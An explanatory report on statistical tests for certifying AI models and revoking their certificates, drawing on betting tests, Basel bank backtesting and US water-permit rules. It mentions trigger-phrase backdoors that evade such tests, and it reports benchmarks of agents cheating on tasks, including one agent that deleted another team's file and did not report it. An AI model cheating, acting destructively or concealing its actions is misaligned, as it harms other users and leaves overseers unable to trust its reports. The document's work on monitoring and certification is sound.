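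For rare behavior, the tolerance is much easier to interpret if the score is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. The distance is then almost exactly the change in the behavior rate, so a tolerance of 0.2 percentage points corresponds to an ε of about 0.002.

The test is very weak in this case. Suppose the rate rises from 0.6% to 1.5%, an increase of more than four times the tolerance. The two models get different scores on only about 2% of prompts, and the best possible bet raises the logarithm of the wealth by an average of 0.00201 per prompt. Dividing by e^ε subtracts 0.002 from the logarithm each time, so the wealth hardly grows and the certifier would need hundreds of thousands of prompts. With a tolerance of 0.3 points, no bet would raise the logarithm on average after this division. Richter and colleagues prove that the test eventually detects a change if the network learns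 to bet profitably enough, but for rare behavior a profitable bet may not exist.

The certifier can fix this by making the charge for the tolerance proportional to the size of the bet. If it bets an amount *c* that harmful answers have become more common, the multiplier becomes

(1 + *c*(*b*′ − *b*))/(1 + 0.002*c*)

This still averages at most 1 for any rise within the tolerance. With *c* at about 0.35 and α at 0.001, it would detect the rise to 1.5% after about 5,600 prompts to each model. It also bets only on increases, whereas the original test would signal just as readily if a model became safer.

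Richter and colleagues say their test isn't designed for highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that makes a model misbehave only when the prompt contains a secret phrase. If none of the test prompts contains the phrase, the scores don't change and the test can't detect the backdoor.

The test can cover several behaviors at once by giving the network several scores per answer. This is straightforward with no tolerance, but a test with a tolerance has only one overall ε, so a certifier couldn't permit a small rise in rudeness while permitting none in help with weapons. Richter and colleagues suggest running separate tests in parallel and dividing α among them. For 20 behaviors and a total α of 0.001, each test would need to reach a wealth of 20,000 instead of 1,000. Because wealth grows exponentially, this takes only about 43% more prompts, or 9,000 instead of 6,300 in the earlier example.

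Sandoval and colleagues study a related problem, in which the tester chooses where each observation comes from. A certifier with 20 categories of harmful request could start with all of them and gradually send more prompts from the category producing the most evidence. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, and in the long run the evidence grows as fast as if the certifier had known the best category from the start. The test shows only that at least one category is in breach, so the certifier would need a further test to identify which.

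### Choosing which answers to label

Careful human grading is expensive compared with prompts, so several papers from 2026 combine betting tests with an AI judge that assesses every answer, and choose which answers people should check. Zhou and colleagues consider a developer that has updated a model and wants to know whether its accuracy has improved, worsened or stayed within a tolerance δ. Their method, SOLD, starts from the judge's average prediction over all the prompts and corrects it using the human labels. It runs four betting tests on the same labels, two to detect a change larger than δ in either direction and two to establish that the change is smaller. Each test signals when its wealth reaches 2/α, which keeps the chance of a wrong decision to at most α.

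Concentrating labels on answers the judge is unsure about gives the most precise estimate for a fixed number of labels, but it works badly with betting. If people rarely check a certain type of answer, each check has to stand for many unchecked answers, so a single confident mistake by the judge would change the estimate greatly. The gambler has to keep every bet small enough to survive that loss, even if the mistake never happens. SOLD therefore sets a minimum labeling rate for each answer, proportional to how far the true result could fall below the judge's prediction.

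In simulations with tolerances of 5 percentage points, the method that concentrated on uncertain answers needed 6.5 times as many labels as SOLD on average. In one setting, the number it needed rose from 1,426 to 2,743 as the judge's accuracy improved from 93.3% to 99.9%. Choosing answers at random and ignoring the judge took about 2.5 times as many labels as SOLD, but using the judge's predictions to correct the estimate from a random sample took only 16% more than SOLD.

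Most of the saving therefore comes from using the judge at all, and a certifier could reasonably keep the simpler random choice. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, reach a similar conclusion for measuring one model's accuracy on a benchmark. Uniform random sampling sometimes did better than the rules they designed for choosing the next question.

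Zhou and colleagues also tested SOLD on real updates. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, random labeling without the judge needed 5.4 times as many labels as SOLD. No method made a wrong decision in 9,600 runs. But the tolerances were 2 and 10 percentage points, and a certifier with a tolerance of 0.2 points would need far more labels.

Their minimum labeling rates suggest that a certifier needs much less human work to prove that a model is over its limit than to prove that it is within it. To prove a breach, the certifier can have people check only the answers that the grader flags, and count all the others as harmless. Any harmful answers that the grader misses will then lower the measured rate, so the error favors the provider. To prove compliance, people also have to check a good sample of the unflagged answers, because any of those could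 be harmful.

### A lifetime limit or an average time between false alarms

Ville's inequality limits the chance that a compliant model *ever* causes a false alarm. Control charts usually guarantee a long average time until a false alarm instead. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) points out that this second guarantee still allows a false alarm to be certain eventually, and allows the risk to be spread very unevenly over time. A rule that fires in week 1 half the time and in week 200 otherwise averages about 100 weeks until a false alarm, but no provider would accept it. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) therefore adds limits on the chance of a false alarm by each date.

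The lifetime guarantee has a serious drawback if the certifier makes a single bet that runs from the day of certification. A gambler who expects a rate of 1.5% loses steadily while the model stays at its 0.6% baseline. After a year, or 104,000 prompts, the wealth is about 10⁻¹¹⁷. If the rate then jumps to 1.5%, the test will take almost two and a half years to signal, because the gambler must first recover those losses.

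The remedy is to start new bets regularly, so that one always begins shortly before or after a change. A CUSUM restarts in a similar way when it returns to zero. The certifier can fund the new bets in two ways, and *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) gives the guarantee for each.

The certifier can divide the initial wealth of 1 among the starting dates. For a one-year certificate, each weekly bet would start with 1/52. The total is still an e-process, so the lifetime limit holds. Alternatively, the certifier can give the gambler a fresh 1 every week and signal when the total reaches a threshold *A*. *E-detectors* (2022) introduced this method, called an *e-detector*. The average time to a false alarm is then at least *A* weeks, and the chance of one within the first *m* weeks is at most *m*/*A*, so the risk cannot be concentrated in the early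 weeks.

The table compares the three approaches for a signal at 1,000 and bets tuned to 1.5%. The false-alarm figures are upper bounds for any model within the 1% limit. The delays assume that the rate jumps to 1.5% at the start of a week, just as a new bet begins.

| Betting scheme | False alarms in a year | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| One bet from certification | At most 0.1% | About 127 weeks, after a good year |
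| 52 weekly bets that share one stake | At most 0.1% | About 5 weeks |
| A full new stake every week | At most 5.2% | About 3 weeks |

A certifier with 500 certificates could expect at most one wrongful signal every two years from the second scheme, but up to 26 a year from the third. The shared stake is better for revocation, where such a large reduction in wrongful signals justifies an extra two weeks' delay. The full weekly stake suits an alarm that only leads to more testing. Such monitoring may continue indefinitely, so the average time between alarms is the more natural measure.

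Either guarantee can fail if the certifier has to estimate the hypothesis it is testing. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) discusses a monitor that uses a sample of past cases to learn what scores look like when a model answers correctly. Its false-alarm limit then holds only with high probability, because the sample may be unrepresentative. A certifier that tests for any rise above a measured baseline has the same problem, since a sufficiently adaptive betting test will eventually signal a rise if the baseline estimate is even slightly too low. A tolerance of 0.2 points guards against this, because it is more than three times the standard error of an eight-week baseline with independent prompts. The 1% limit is the safer basis for revocation because it requires no estimate.

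### The Bristol and Shipman data

The best-known evidence on how early such tests signal comes from medicine. *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied Wald's test to past deaths, after adjusting for how likely each patient was to die anyway. The data included records of heart surgery on babies at the Bristol Royal Infirmary from 1984 to 1995, and records of older patients of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor whom a public inquiry found to have murdered at least 215 people.

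With thresholds that Spiegelhalter and colleagues call reasonable, the test could have signaled in Bristol after publication of the 1991 national register of heart surgery, about four years before the records end. For Shipman, it could have signaled in 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and which doctors they compared him with. Police arrested him in 1998. The test showed no significant deviation in the third case, a team of heart surgeons in London.

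The 12-year gap between the two Shipman dates shows how much the comparison matters. The earlier date is also hypothetical. Spiegelhalter and Best explain in *Shipman's statistical legacy* (2004) that nobody had data on the death rates of individual family doctors at the time. Later researchers could assemble them only from 1993 onward. A certifier is better placed because it creates its own data and can send more prompts whenever it needs to.

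Spiegelhalter and Best also describe researchers using a CUSUM to monitor 1,009 family doctors together, with data from 1993 to 1999. Twelve doctors signaled, including Shipman. The other 11 had more deaths than the model expected, probably because many of their patients died in care homes rather than simply by chance. A provider's mix of users could mislead a certifier in the same way. Spiegelhalter and Best recommend using such charts for screening, followed by a cautious investigation in several stages.

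*Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* applied Wald's test to 23,020 heart bypass admissions in Massachusetts between 2002 and 2007. Over 83 hospital-years, the test gave six alerts at three hospitals, while the state's public reports identified five cases of high mortality at two hospitals. This is reasonable agreement, but five cases are too few for a good estimate of how often the test misses high mortality.

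All of these studies looked back at records after the events. Gombay, Hussein and Steiner (2011) note that rare adverse events call for cumulative monitoring over time instead of a routine annual examination, and the St George's transplant program shows what can happen without it. The hospital suspended the program in September 2000 over concern that more patients were dying than before, and newspapers reported that eight of the last ten patients had died. Poloniecki and colleagues then applied seven tests to the whole series, and three of the seven indicated at the end that mortality was too high. They concluded that nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate when people decide to test, and choose the test, after seeing bad results. A certifier should therefore publish its test, including the bets, the limit and α, before it issues the certificate.

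## Choosing the cut-off

A sequential test keeps the chance of a wrongful revocation below α, but the certifier still has to choose α and the limit, and decide whether to revoke when the evidence is inconclusive. With 2,000 prompts a week, the evidence will often be inconclusive. Suppose the limit is 1% and 28 of the 2,000 answers are harmful. The measured rate is 1.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.97% to 2.02%. Because the interval includes rates on both sides of the limit, the certifier can't prove that the model has breached it, and the provider can't prove that the model has complied.

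### The burden of proof

If the certifier has to prove a breach, it revokes only when the lower end of the interval is above the limit. With 2,000 prompts, this takes at least 29 harmful answers. If the provider has to prove compliance, as Saparning proposes for safety-critical uses, the model keeps its certification only when the upper end is below the limit, which allows at most 11 harmful answers. A count from 12 to 28 proves neither a breach nor compliance, so the decision goes against the party with the burden of proof.

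| Rule for one week's test | Model at 0.6% loses its certificate | Model at 1% loses its certificate | Model at 1.5% keeps its certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifier must prove a breach (29 or more) | Almost never | 3.4% | 40% |
| Provider must prove compliance (12 or more) | 54% | 98% | Almost never |

Pooling four weeks of answers narrows the disputed range. With 8,000 answers, 62 or fewer harmful ones count as proof of compliance, and 98 or more count as proof of a breach. A model whose rate of harmful answers stays at its 0.6% baseline would then fall within the compliance cut-off about 98% of the time.

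Two papers from 2026 use the upper end of the confidence interval. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that chooses a response when a deployed image classifier may have drifted. People label a random sample of recent cases, and the program computes an upper bound on the error rate that remains valid however often the operator checks it. If the bound is at or below 20%, the program makes only adjustments that need few resources. Above 20%, it sends cases to a person and schedules a rollback or retraining.

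On three streams of images, this program had one safety violation in total, compared with 26 without the bound, but adding the bound raised operating costs by 26 to 32%. The proof guarantees with 95% probability that the bound exceeds 20% whenever the error rate does. It doesn't limit false alarms, so a good classifier may still hand over its cases quite often. Compliance is easy to prove because the 20% limit is high. If the classifier gets every labelled case right, about 16 labels bring an ordinary 95% upper bound below 20%, whereas a 1% limit needs about 380.

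Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, describe a protocol that certifies words rather than models. Two AI agents judge whether a term applies to each of a series of events. The term enters their shared vocabulary only if the upper bound on how often they contradict each other is no higher than a set limit, which was 5% in the simulations. The protocol repeats the test on new events and withdraws any term that no longer passes.

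In the simulations, this burden of proof kept terms from passing even when the agents rarely contradicted each other. Two agents with identical policies, differing only through a little random noise, contradicted each other about 2% of the time, well within the limit, yet an average of only 3.8 of the six terms passed. The rule did work when the researchers introduced drift. Contradictions rose from 2.2% to 4.6% if the vocabulary stayed frozen, but retesting removed the affected term and brought them back to about 2%.

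A wrongful sanction does fairly little harm in both papers, since a person checks some extra images or two agents lose the use of a word. Revoking a certificate can take a product away from its customers, so the certifier should have to prove a breach while the certificate is in force. The provider should have to prove compliance when it first applies and at renewal. By renewal, the certifier has a year's results from 104,000 prompts, and the provider of a model with a steady rate of 0.9% could prove compliance about nine times in ten. Requiring proof at renewal also stops a model from staying certified indefinitely at a rate too close to the limit for anyone to prove a breach.

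### The Basel zones

Bank supervisors make a similar decision about a rate of 1%. A bank may use its own risk model to calculate how much capital it needs against trading losses, as long as the model keeps passing a check called *backtesting*. Every day the model forecasts a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days, and a day with a larger loss is an *exception*. Under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, the supervisor counts exceptions over 250 trading days, or about a year, and an accurate model averages 2.5 in that time.

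| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Capital multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5–9 | From 1.70 to 1.92, rising with each exception |
| Red | At least 10 | 2.00 |

A bank in the amber zone has to hold more capital. In the red zone, the supervisor raises the multiplier automatically and may forbid the bank to use the model. Banks in every zone have to document and explain each exception.

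The Committee explains its reasoning in *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, which calculates how often different cut-offs would lead to the wrong decision. A model's *coverage* is the share of days on which the loss stays within the forecast, and an accurate model has 99% coverage.

| Reject the model at | Accurate models wrongly rejected | 98% coverage, wrongly accepted | 97% coverage, wrongly accepted | 95% coverage, wrongly accepted |
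|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 exceptions | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 7 exceptions | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 exceptions | Less than 0.1% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |

A cut-off of five would reject about one accurate model in nine. A cut-off of ten would almost never reject an accurate model, but it would accept 77.9% of models with 97% coverage, which have three times as many exceptions as they should. The Basel Committee rejected a single threshold because it found none that kept both errors low for all the relevant inaccurate models. In the amber zone, where the result could come from an accurate or an inaccurate model, the Committee wants the supervisor to encourage the bank to present more information before taking action.

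The zone boundaries come from the probabilities for an accurate model. The amber zone starts at the smallest number of exceptions for which the chance of that many *or fewer* is at least 95%, and the red zone at the smallest for which it is at least 99.99%. Amber therefore starts at five exceptions, where the chance is 95.88%. About 10.8% of accurate models end up in the amber zone or worse, not 4%, because the 95.88% includes models with exactly five exceptions, which are already in the amber zone. A certifier that copies this rule should check which probability it is using.

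Five exceptions are weak evidence that a model is inaccurate, because they are only about 1.6 times as likely from a model with 97% coverage as from an accurate one. Ten exceptions are about 440 times as likely. The multipliers allow for this weakness by setting the penalty to correct the estimated error. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest 98% coverage, and if losses follow a normal curve, the forecast has to be about 1.13 times as large to restore 99%. Raising the multiplier from 1.50 to 1.70 makes this correction. The same calculation for ten exceptions gives 1.33, which matches the rise from 1.50 to 2.00. The Committee warns that real losses have fatter tails than a normal curve, so the multiplier may need to rise more.

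In the running example, with its 1% limit, the Basel method starts the amber zone at 28 harmful answers out of 2,000 and the red zone at 38. In a single week, a model that gives harmful answers 1.5% of the time would land in green about a third of the time, in amber nearly 60%, and in red about 9%. A model with a 3% rate would almost always land in red. A bank supervisor can't create more trading days, but after an amber week the certifier can immediately send another 8,000 prompts.

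The Basel rules also cover missing data. If a bank can't calculate its profit or its forecast for a day, that day counts as an exception, so the bank gains nothing by losing records. A certifier could count unanswered prompts as harmful for the same reason. It should retry them first, though, because an ordinary outage that lost 1% of the prompts would use up the whole limit.

### Trading desks and the attribution test

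Supervisors also test each of a bank's trading desks separately. A desk that has more than 12 exceptions in a year against the 99% forecast, or more than 30 against a 97.5% forecast, loses the right to use the bank's own model and must calculate its capital by a standard formula. These cut-offs are very lenient, since an accurate desk would average 2.5 exceptions a year against the 99% forecast and 6.25 against the 97.5% forecast. An accurate desk would exceed 12 by chance about twice in a million years. Just over half of desks whose 99% forecast held on only 95% of days would also stay within that cut-off.

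There is a good argument for a lenient cut-off for individual desks when a bank has many of them. With a cut-off of five exceptions, about 11 of 100 accurate desks would lose their eligibility each year by chance. The bank-wide test has stricter boundaries and can catch a smaller problem that affects many desks at once.

Backtesting can't show whether the risk model leaves out something that matters to a desk's profits. Supervisors check this with the *profit-and-loss attribution test*, which compares two series of daily profits over 250 days. One comes from the risk model and the other from the pricing systems that the desk itself uses. The test has two parts:

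- The *Spearman correlation* ranks the days by profit in each series and measures how well the rankings agree.
- The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic* is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, so it shows whether profits of each size are equally common in both series.

A desk is in the green zone if the correlation is above 0.80 and the gap is below 0.09. It is in the red zone, and ineligible to use the model, if the correlation is below 0.70 or the gap is above 0.12. Any other desk is in the amber zone and faces a capital surcharge.

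The Basel Committee assigns a p-value of 0.055 to a gap of 0.12, meaning that two independent samples from the same distribution would differ by at least that much about 5.5% of the time. But the two profit series describe the same positions on the same days, so they aren't independent and should normally agree much more closely. The rate of wrongful failures is probably lower than 5.5%, but finding out how much lower requires data from real desks.

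Britain's bank regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, has decided that it needs more of that data. Its consultation paper *CP9/26*, published on June 19, 2026, reports that banks question the cut-offs and doubt whether the test can always tell good models from poor ones. UK rules already included a first year in which banks would report the results but no desk would automatically lose its eligibility. The regulator proposed extending this period to three years. Because the rules take effect on January 1, 2028, automatic loss of eligibility would then start in 2031 at the earliest. The regulator could still act if it had significant concerns about a model. The consultation closed on September 18.

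A certifier should probably begin with a similar trial period, in which it publishes its test results but doesn't revoke certificates automatically. Testing twenty models weekly for a year would produce about 1,000 results, enough for a rough check of the false-alarm rate, whereas testing a single model for a year would produce too few. The certifier should keep the power to act on a severe breach during the trial, as the UK regulator does.

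### A cut-off based on costs

The Basel boundaries start from error probabilities, and the Committee doesn't derive 95% or 99.99% from anything more basic. A certifier can instead start from the costs of its mistakes. Let *F* be the cost of a false revocation and *M* the cost of a miss, meaning another week in which people rely on a model that is in breach. If the probability of a breach, given the test results, is *P*, then revoking has an average cost of (1 − *P*)*F* and waiting has an average cost of *PM*. The certifier should revoke when waiting costs more, which means when

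*P*/(1 − *P*) > *F*/*M*

*P* depends on the count and on how common breaches are. Let π be the probability of a breach before the test, and let Λ be the probability of the observed count for a model in breach, divided by its probability for a compliant model. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the test are Λ times the odds before it, so the certifier should revoke when

Λ > (*F*/*M*) × (1 − π)/π

The certifier needs stronger evidence if false revocations are expensive or breaches are rare.

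The studies of hosted models described earlier found roughly 0.9 to 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. If a model changes twice a year, one change in ten takes it over the limit, and each breach lasts five weeks, the model will be in breach about 2% of the time, so π is about 0.02. The one-in-ten and five-week figures are guesses, so the table also gives cut-offs for values of π ten times lower and higher. It compares a compliant model that gives harmful answers 0.6% of the time with a breaching model that gives them 1.5% of the time. For these rates, ln Λ is about *x* ln(30/12) − 18, where *x* is the number of harmful answers in 2,000.

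| Probability of a breach before the test | False revocation costs 10 times as much | Equal costs | Miss costs 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 29 | 27 | 24 |
| 2% | 27 | 24 | 22 |
| 20% | 24 | 22 | 19 |

Nobody has precise estimates of π or the cost ratio, but the certifier doesn't need them, because a tenfold change in either moves the cut-off by only about 2.5 harmful answers. The certifier can also use a different row when it has other information. For example, if a change test has just raised an alarm, a breach is more likely than usual, so a lower cut-off is appropriate.

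This calculation leaves out models with rates between 0.6% and 1.5%. With a cut-off of 24, a model exactly at the permitted limit of 1% would lose its certificate in about 21% of weeks. For revocation, the comparison should therefore use the worst model the certificate allows as its compliant model. With π at 2% and false revocations weighted ten times as heavily as misses, this raises the cut-off from 27 to 40. A model at 1.5% would reach 40 in less than 5% of weeks, so one week's data is too little for this decision. With four weeks' data, the cut-off is 114 out of 8,000. A model at 1.5% would reach it about 72% of the time, and a model at the limit about 0.02% of the time.

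Besides waiting or revoking, the certifier can run more tests. In the middle cell of the table, with 24 harmful answers, a breach is about as likely as not, so the certifier has about an even chance of being wrong either way. Another 8,000 prompts would nearly always settle whether the rate is 0.6% or 1.5%, at a small fraction of the cost of either mistake. Lamaakal and colleagues include this option in their program, which assigns each label a cost of 0.05 units, compared with 1 unit for a round of adapting the classifier. The program requests more labels when the signs of drift grow stronger or when its bound is too loose to be useful.

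One can also work backward from an existing cut-off to the relative harm of false rejections and misses that would justify it. Suppose 2% of banks' models had 97% coverage and the rest were accurate. Rejecting models at ten exceptions but not at nine would be right if a false rejection did between about three and nine times as much harm as a miss. That ratio seems reasonable for a bank that would have to rebuild its risk model, but the same rule would be much too lenient for a certificate that covers help with biological weapons.

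The main objection to basing the cut-off on *F*/*M* is that false revocations hurt the provider while most misses hurt the public, so the two will never agree on the ratio. The certifier has to choose one anyway, because every cut-off implies a ratio, and publishing it at least lets people debate it directly. The certifier could estimate *M* for a given behavior from the product's traffic. If users send 100,000 harmful requests a week, a model that gives harmful answers to 1.5% of them produces 500 more such answers a week than a model at the 1% limit, and the certifier can then judge how bad those 500 answers would be.

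### One limit for all models or one for each

A certificate can set the same limit for every model or base each model's limit on its own baseline. The choice matters because models differ greatly. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, scored as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

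| Model | Cheating rate | Highest rate allowed under a fixed 10% limit | Highest rate allowed at 1.5 times the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 10% | 1.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 10% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 10% | 12.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Not certifiable | 76.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Not certifiable | 94.2% |

A purely relative limit is too lenient at one end of the table and too strict at the other. Gemini 3.8 Flash could cheat in 90% of runs and keep its certificate, while GPT-6.2 Astra would lose its certificate for cheating in 1.2%. A relative limit would also reward providers whose models behave badly at certification, because a higher initial rate permits a higher rate later. But under the fixed limit, Astra could become 12 times as likely to cheat without any consequence, and customers who chose it for its low rate would presumably want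 to know about the increase.

Relative limits also need much more data for good models. A certifier would need about 130 independent runs to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 8% to 16%, with a 5% false-alarm rate. Detecting a doubling from 0.8% to 1.6% would take about 1,500. The tracker's intervals are wide for this purpose. Faisal reports an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so the model's true rate could be well under a third of the published figure or almost twice as high.

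A fixed limit applies only to the test it was set for. Gray Swan's benchmark uses ordinary tasks, while the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026). A model that cheats in 5% of runs on one set of tasks could cheat in 20% on another, so "at most 10% cheating" means little unless the certificate names the test, its tasks and its definition of cheating.

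An average can also hide a serious failure. An agent that always cheated in one of Gray Swan's 25 scenarios and never in the other 24 would score 4%, almost the same as Claude Opus 5.5. If that scenario involved deleting other people's files, few customers would think 4% described the agent fairly. The certifier could set a second, looser limit for each scenario, much as the Basel rules set one for each trading desk.

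These problems are a reason to use the arrangement in the running example, where a fixed limit triggers revocation and a relative tolerance triggers closer examination. The fixed limit should depend on how much harm people will accept from the behavior, not on what most models achieve. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest something similar for their shared vocabularies, with limits of about 2 to 5% for safety-critical uses and 10 to 20% for exploratory ones.

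A certifier could also offer several fixed limits, such as 1%, 5% and 10%, and certify each model at the strictest one its provider can prove it meets. On its current results, Claude Opus 5.5 would qualify only for the 10% certificate, because its interval extends to 7.8%. Its provider could pay for more runs to try for 5%. This approach would give good models a limit close enough to their actual behavior to be useful, without giving bad models a lenient limit just because they started out bad.

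### Many behaviors and models at once

Gray Swan lists 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. Not every model has been tested on every benchmark, but a certifier that ran all the combinations would have 1,326 results. If every model were exactly at its limit and each test had a 5% false-alarm rate, about 66 of those results would be false alarms.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. To limit the chance of any false alarm in the whole set to 5%, each test gets 5%/1,326, or about 0.004%. The 5% limit holds even if the results are related, for example because the same attack works on several models. With a fixed sample, however, the correction makes harmful models harder to catch. In the running example, it raises the cut-off from 28 harmful answers to 41, and the chance of catching a model that gives harmful answers 1.5%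 of the time falls from about 67% to 3% in a single week.

Sequential tests lose much less, as the earlier example with 20 behaviors showed. Even with α divided among 1,326 tests, catching a model at 1.5% takes about 12,900 prompts instead of 6,300, or six and a half weeks instead of three.

A less strict method, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. The certifier computes a p-value for each of *m* tests and sorts them from smallest to largest. It then finds the last p-value that is at most *qi*/*m*, where *i* is its position in the list and *q* is the permitted share of false alarms, and flags that result and all those before it.

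Suppose a certifier tests 20 behaviors, the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012 and 0.03, and all the others are above 0.1. With the false discovery rate *q* set at 10%, the first four Benjamini-Hochberg thresholds are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, so the certifier flags three behaviors. A Bonferroni correction at 5% would use a threshold of 0.0025 for every behavior and flag only one. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure assumes that the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction.

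Controlling the false discovery rate is a good way to decide which models to retest, because a few wasted retests matter little if most of the others find something. It is a poor basis for revocation, because a provider that wrongly loses its certificate is not helped if most other revocations were correct. A provider's result would also depend on its competitors, since the threshold for each p-value becomes easier to meet when other models do badly. In the example, a p-value of 0.012 is enough for an alarm only because two others are smaller. For revocation, the certifier should divide α among the tests, even though this is slower.

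The problem is reversed when the provider has to prove compliance. If a certificate requires a model to pass on all 20 behaviors, and each test has at most a 5% chance of passing a model that is over the limit, then a model over the limit on any behavior has at most a 5% chance of being certified. Protecting the public therefore requires no correction for multiple tests, but the provider's risk of failing at least one test grows with the number of behaviors. A model at 0.6% on every behavior, tested with 8,000 prompts per behavior, would fail at least one test about 35% of the time.

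Schoenegger and colleagues avoid this by certifying each term separately, so that one failure doesn't affect the rest. But their guarantee then covers only one term at a time. If all six terms had contradiction rates just above the limit, the chance of wrongly certifying at least one could be as high as 26%. Issuing a separate certificate for each behavior would create the same problem, and a customer who relied on all 20 behaviors would need stricter tests than one who relied on a single behavior.

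## Combining severity and persistence

The harm from a breach depends on how far the model exceeds its limit and for how long. A single cut-off on the rate can't account for both well. Suppose a certified model receives 10 million harmful requests a week of the kind its certificate covers. At a behavior rate of 1.5%, it gives 50,000 more harmful answers a week than the 1% limit allows, or 1.3 million more over 26 weeks. At 5%, it exceeds the limit by 400,000 harmful answers in one week.

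A cut-off of 40 harmful answers in the weekly test of 2,000 prompts would catch the short breach at once, since a model at 5% gives about 100. But a model at 1.5% gives about 30, and would take more than 20 weeks on average to reach 40 in a single week. A rule based on the half-year average would catch the long breach but miss the short one, because a model that spends one week at 5% and the other 25 at its 0.6% baseline averages only 0.77%.

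The certifier therefore needs a *severity trigger*, based on how bad a breach is, and a *persistence trigger*, based on how long it lasts or how often it recurs.

### Adding up the excess harm

The comparison above puts both breaches on one scale, the number of failures beyond what the certificate permits:

excess failures = *N* × Σ max(0, *p*ₜ − *L*)

Here *N* is the number of relevant requests a week, *p*ₜ is the true rate in week *t*, and *L* is the limit. By this measure, eight weeks at 1.5% do as much harm as one week at 5%. The formula ignores weeks below the limit, so they don't offset weeks above it. If they did, an ordinary week at 0.6% would offset 40,000 excess failures, and ten such weeks would offset the week at 5%.

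The certifier has only test counts, and putting them straight into the formula exaggerates the harm. A model exactly at the limit gives more than 20 harmful answers in some weeks by chance, and the formula counts those weeks without subtracting the low ones. Over half a year, the model would appear to have caused about 230,000 excess failures when it had caused none. A better method is to establish that there was a breach and when it began, for instance with a CUSUM, and then pool all the counts since that date. For the 26-week breach, this gives an estimate of 1.3 million, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.0 to 1.6 million.

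Even a perfect count treats all failures as equal, though one answer that gives real help with a nerve agent matters more than thousands that explain how to pick a lock. Weighting failures by severity works poorly in a small sample. Suppose one harmful answer in 100 is grave and counts as 1,000 ordinary ones. A model at its baseline would score about 12 in 89% of weeks and more than 1,000 in the rest, so the score would depend mostly on whether a grave answer happened to turn up. Grave failures therefore need their own limit and trigger.

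### Water permits

US water regulation combines severity with persistence in a way that a certifier could copy. A factory or sewage works that discharges into a river needs a permit, which sets limits on each pollutant, and it reports its own measurements. Any exceedance is a violation. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Noncompliance and program reporting by the Director* (2018) puts the more serious ones in Category I and the rest in Category II, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes both every quarter. A plant's monthly averages can put it in Category I in two ways:

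- It exceeds the limit by at least 40% in two months out of six. For most metals, cyanide, chlorine and organic chemicals, 20% is enough.
- It exceeds the limit by any amount in four months out of six.

EPA's training course *Effluent Exceedance Violations on the NPDES Noncompliance Report (NNCR)* (2024) includes the example of a plant whose threshold is 40% over its limit. The plant is over the limit by 50% in the first month, 12% in the second and 2% in the fifth. It stays in Category II because only one month exceeds the threshold and only three exceed the limit at all.

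Under these two rules, a plant that discharged ten times its limit for one month would also stay in Category II. A plant that broke a daily maximum, however badly, would stay there too, because the rules apply only to monthly averages. The Basel zones have a similar gap because they depend on the number of exceptions, regardless of size.

Other provisions partly fill the gap. Some permit requirements have no numeric limit, such as a duty to follow good management practices. Breaking one of these puts a plant in Category I at once if the violation "caused or could cause" effects on water quality, such as fish kills, oil sheens or beach closings. EPA or the state's permitting director also has discretion to move any violation, or group of violations, into Category I if it is "of concern". Examples in the Code include repeat violations at one site, geographic clusters, and companies with violations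 at several facilities.

A certifier could use the same discretion when a provider has small breaches in five different models and none of the breaches meets a numerical trigger. But a provider can't plan around someone's judgment, so the certifier should publish its reasons each time and use this discretion to order a closer examination, not to revoke certification.

Category I doesn't itself impose a penalty. Under the Code, enforcement is a separate decision based on the facts, the law and agency policy. Once a regulator has taken action, it may set a temporary *enforcement limit*. According to EPA's course, any exceedance of that limit falls in Category I immediately, with no tolerance. In one of the course's examples, the enforcement limit for nitrate is 35.0 milligrams per liter, which the plant can meet, instead of the ordinary 31.5.

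Factories that discharge into public sewers face parallel rules based on shares of measurements. Under *Significant Non-Compliance Criteria* (2025) from HRSD, a Virginia sewer authority, a factory is in significant noncompliance if at least 66% of its measurements of a pollutant over six months exceed the limit by any amount. Under the severity rule, it is also in significant noncompliance if at least 33% reach a higher threshold. A town code on eCode360 sets that threshold at 1.4 times the limit for fats, oils, grease, suspended solids and oxygen demand, and 1.2 times for everything else except acidity. In an example from *Significant Non-Compliance*, a guide for such firms, seven of ten copper samples exceed the limit, so the firm fails the 66% rule.

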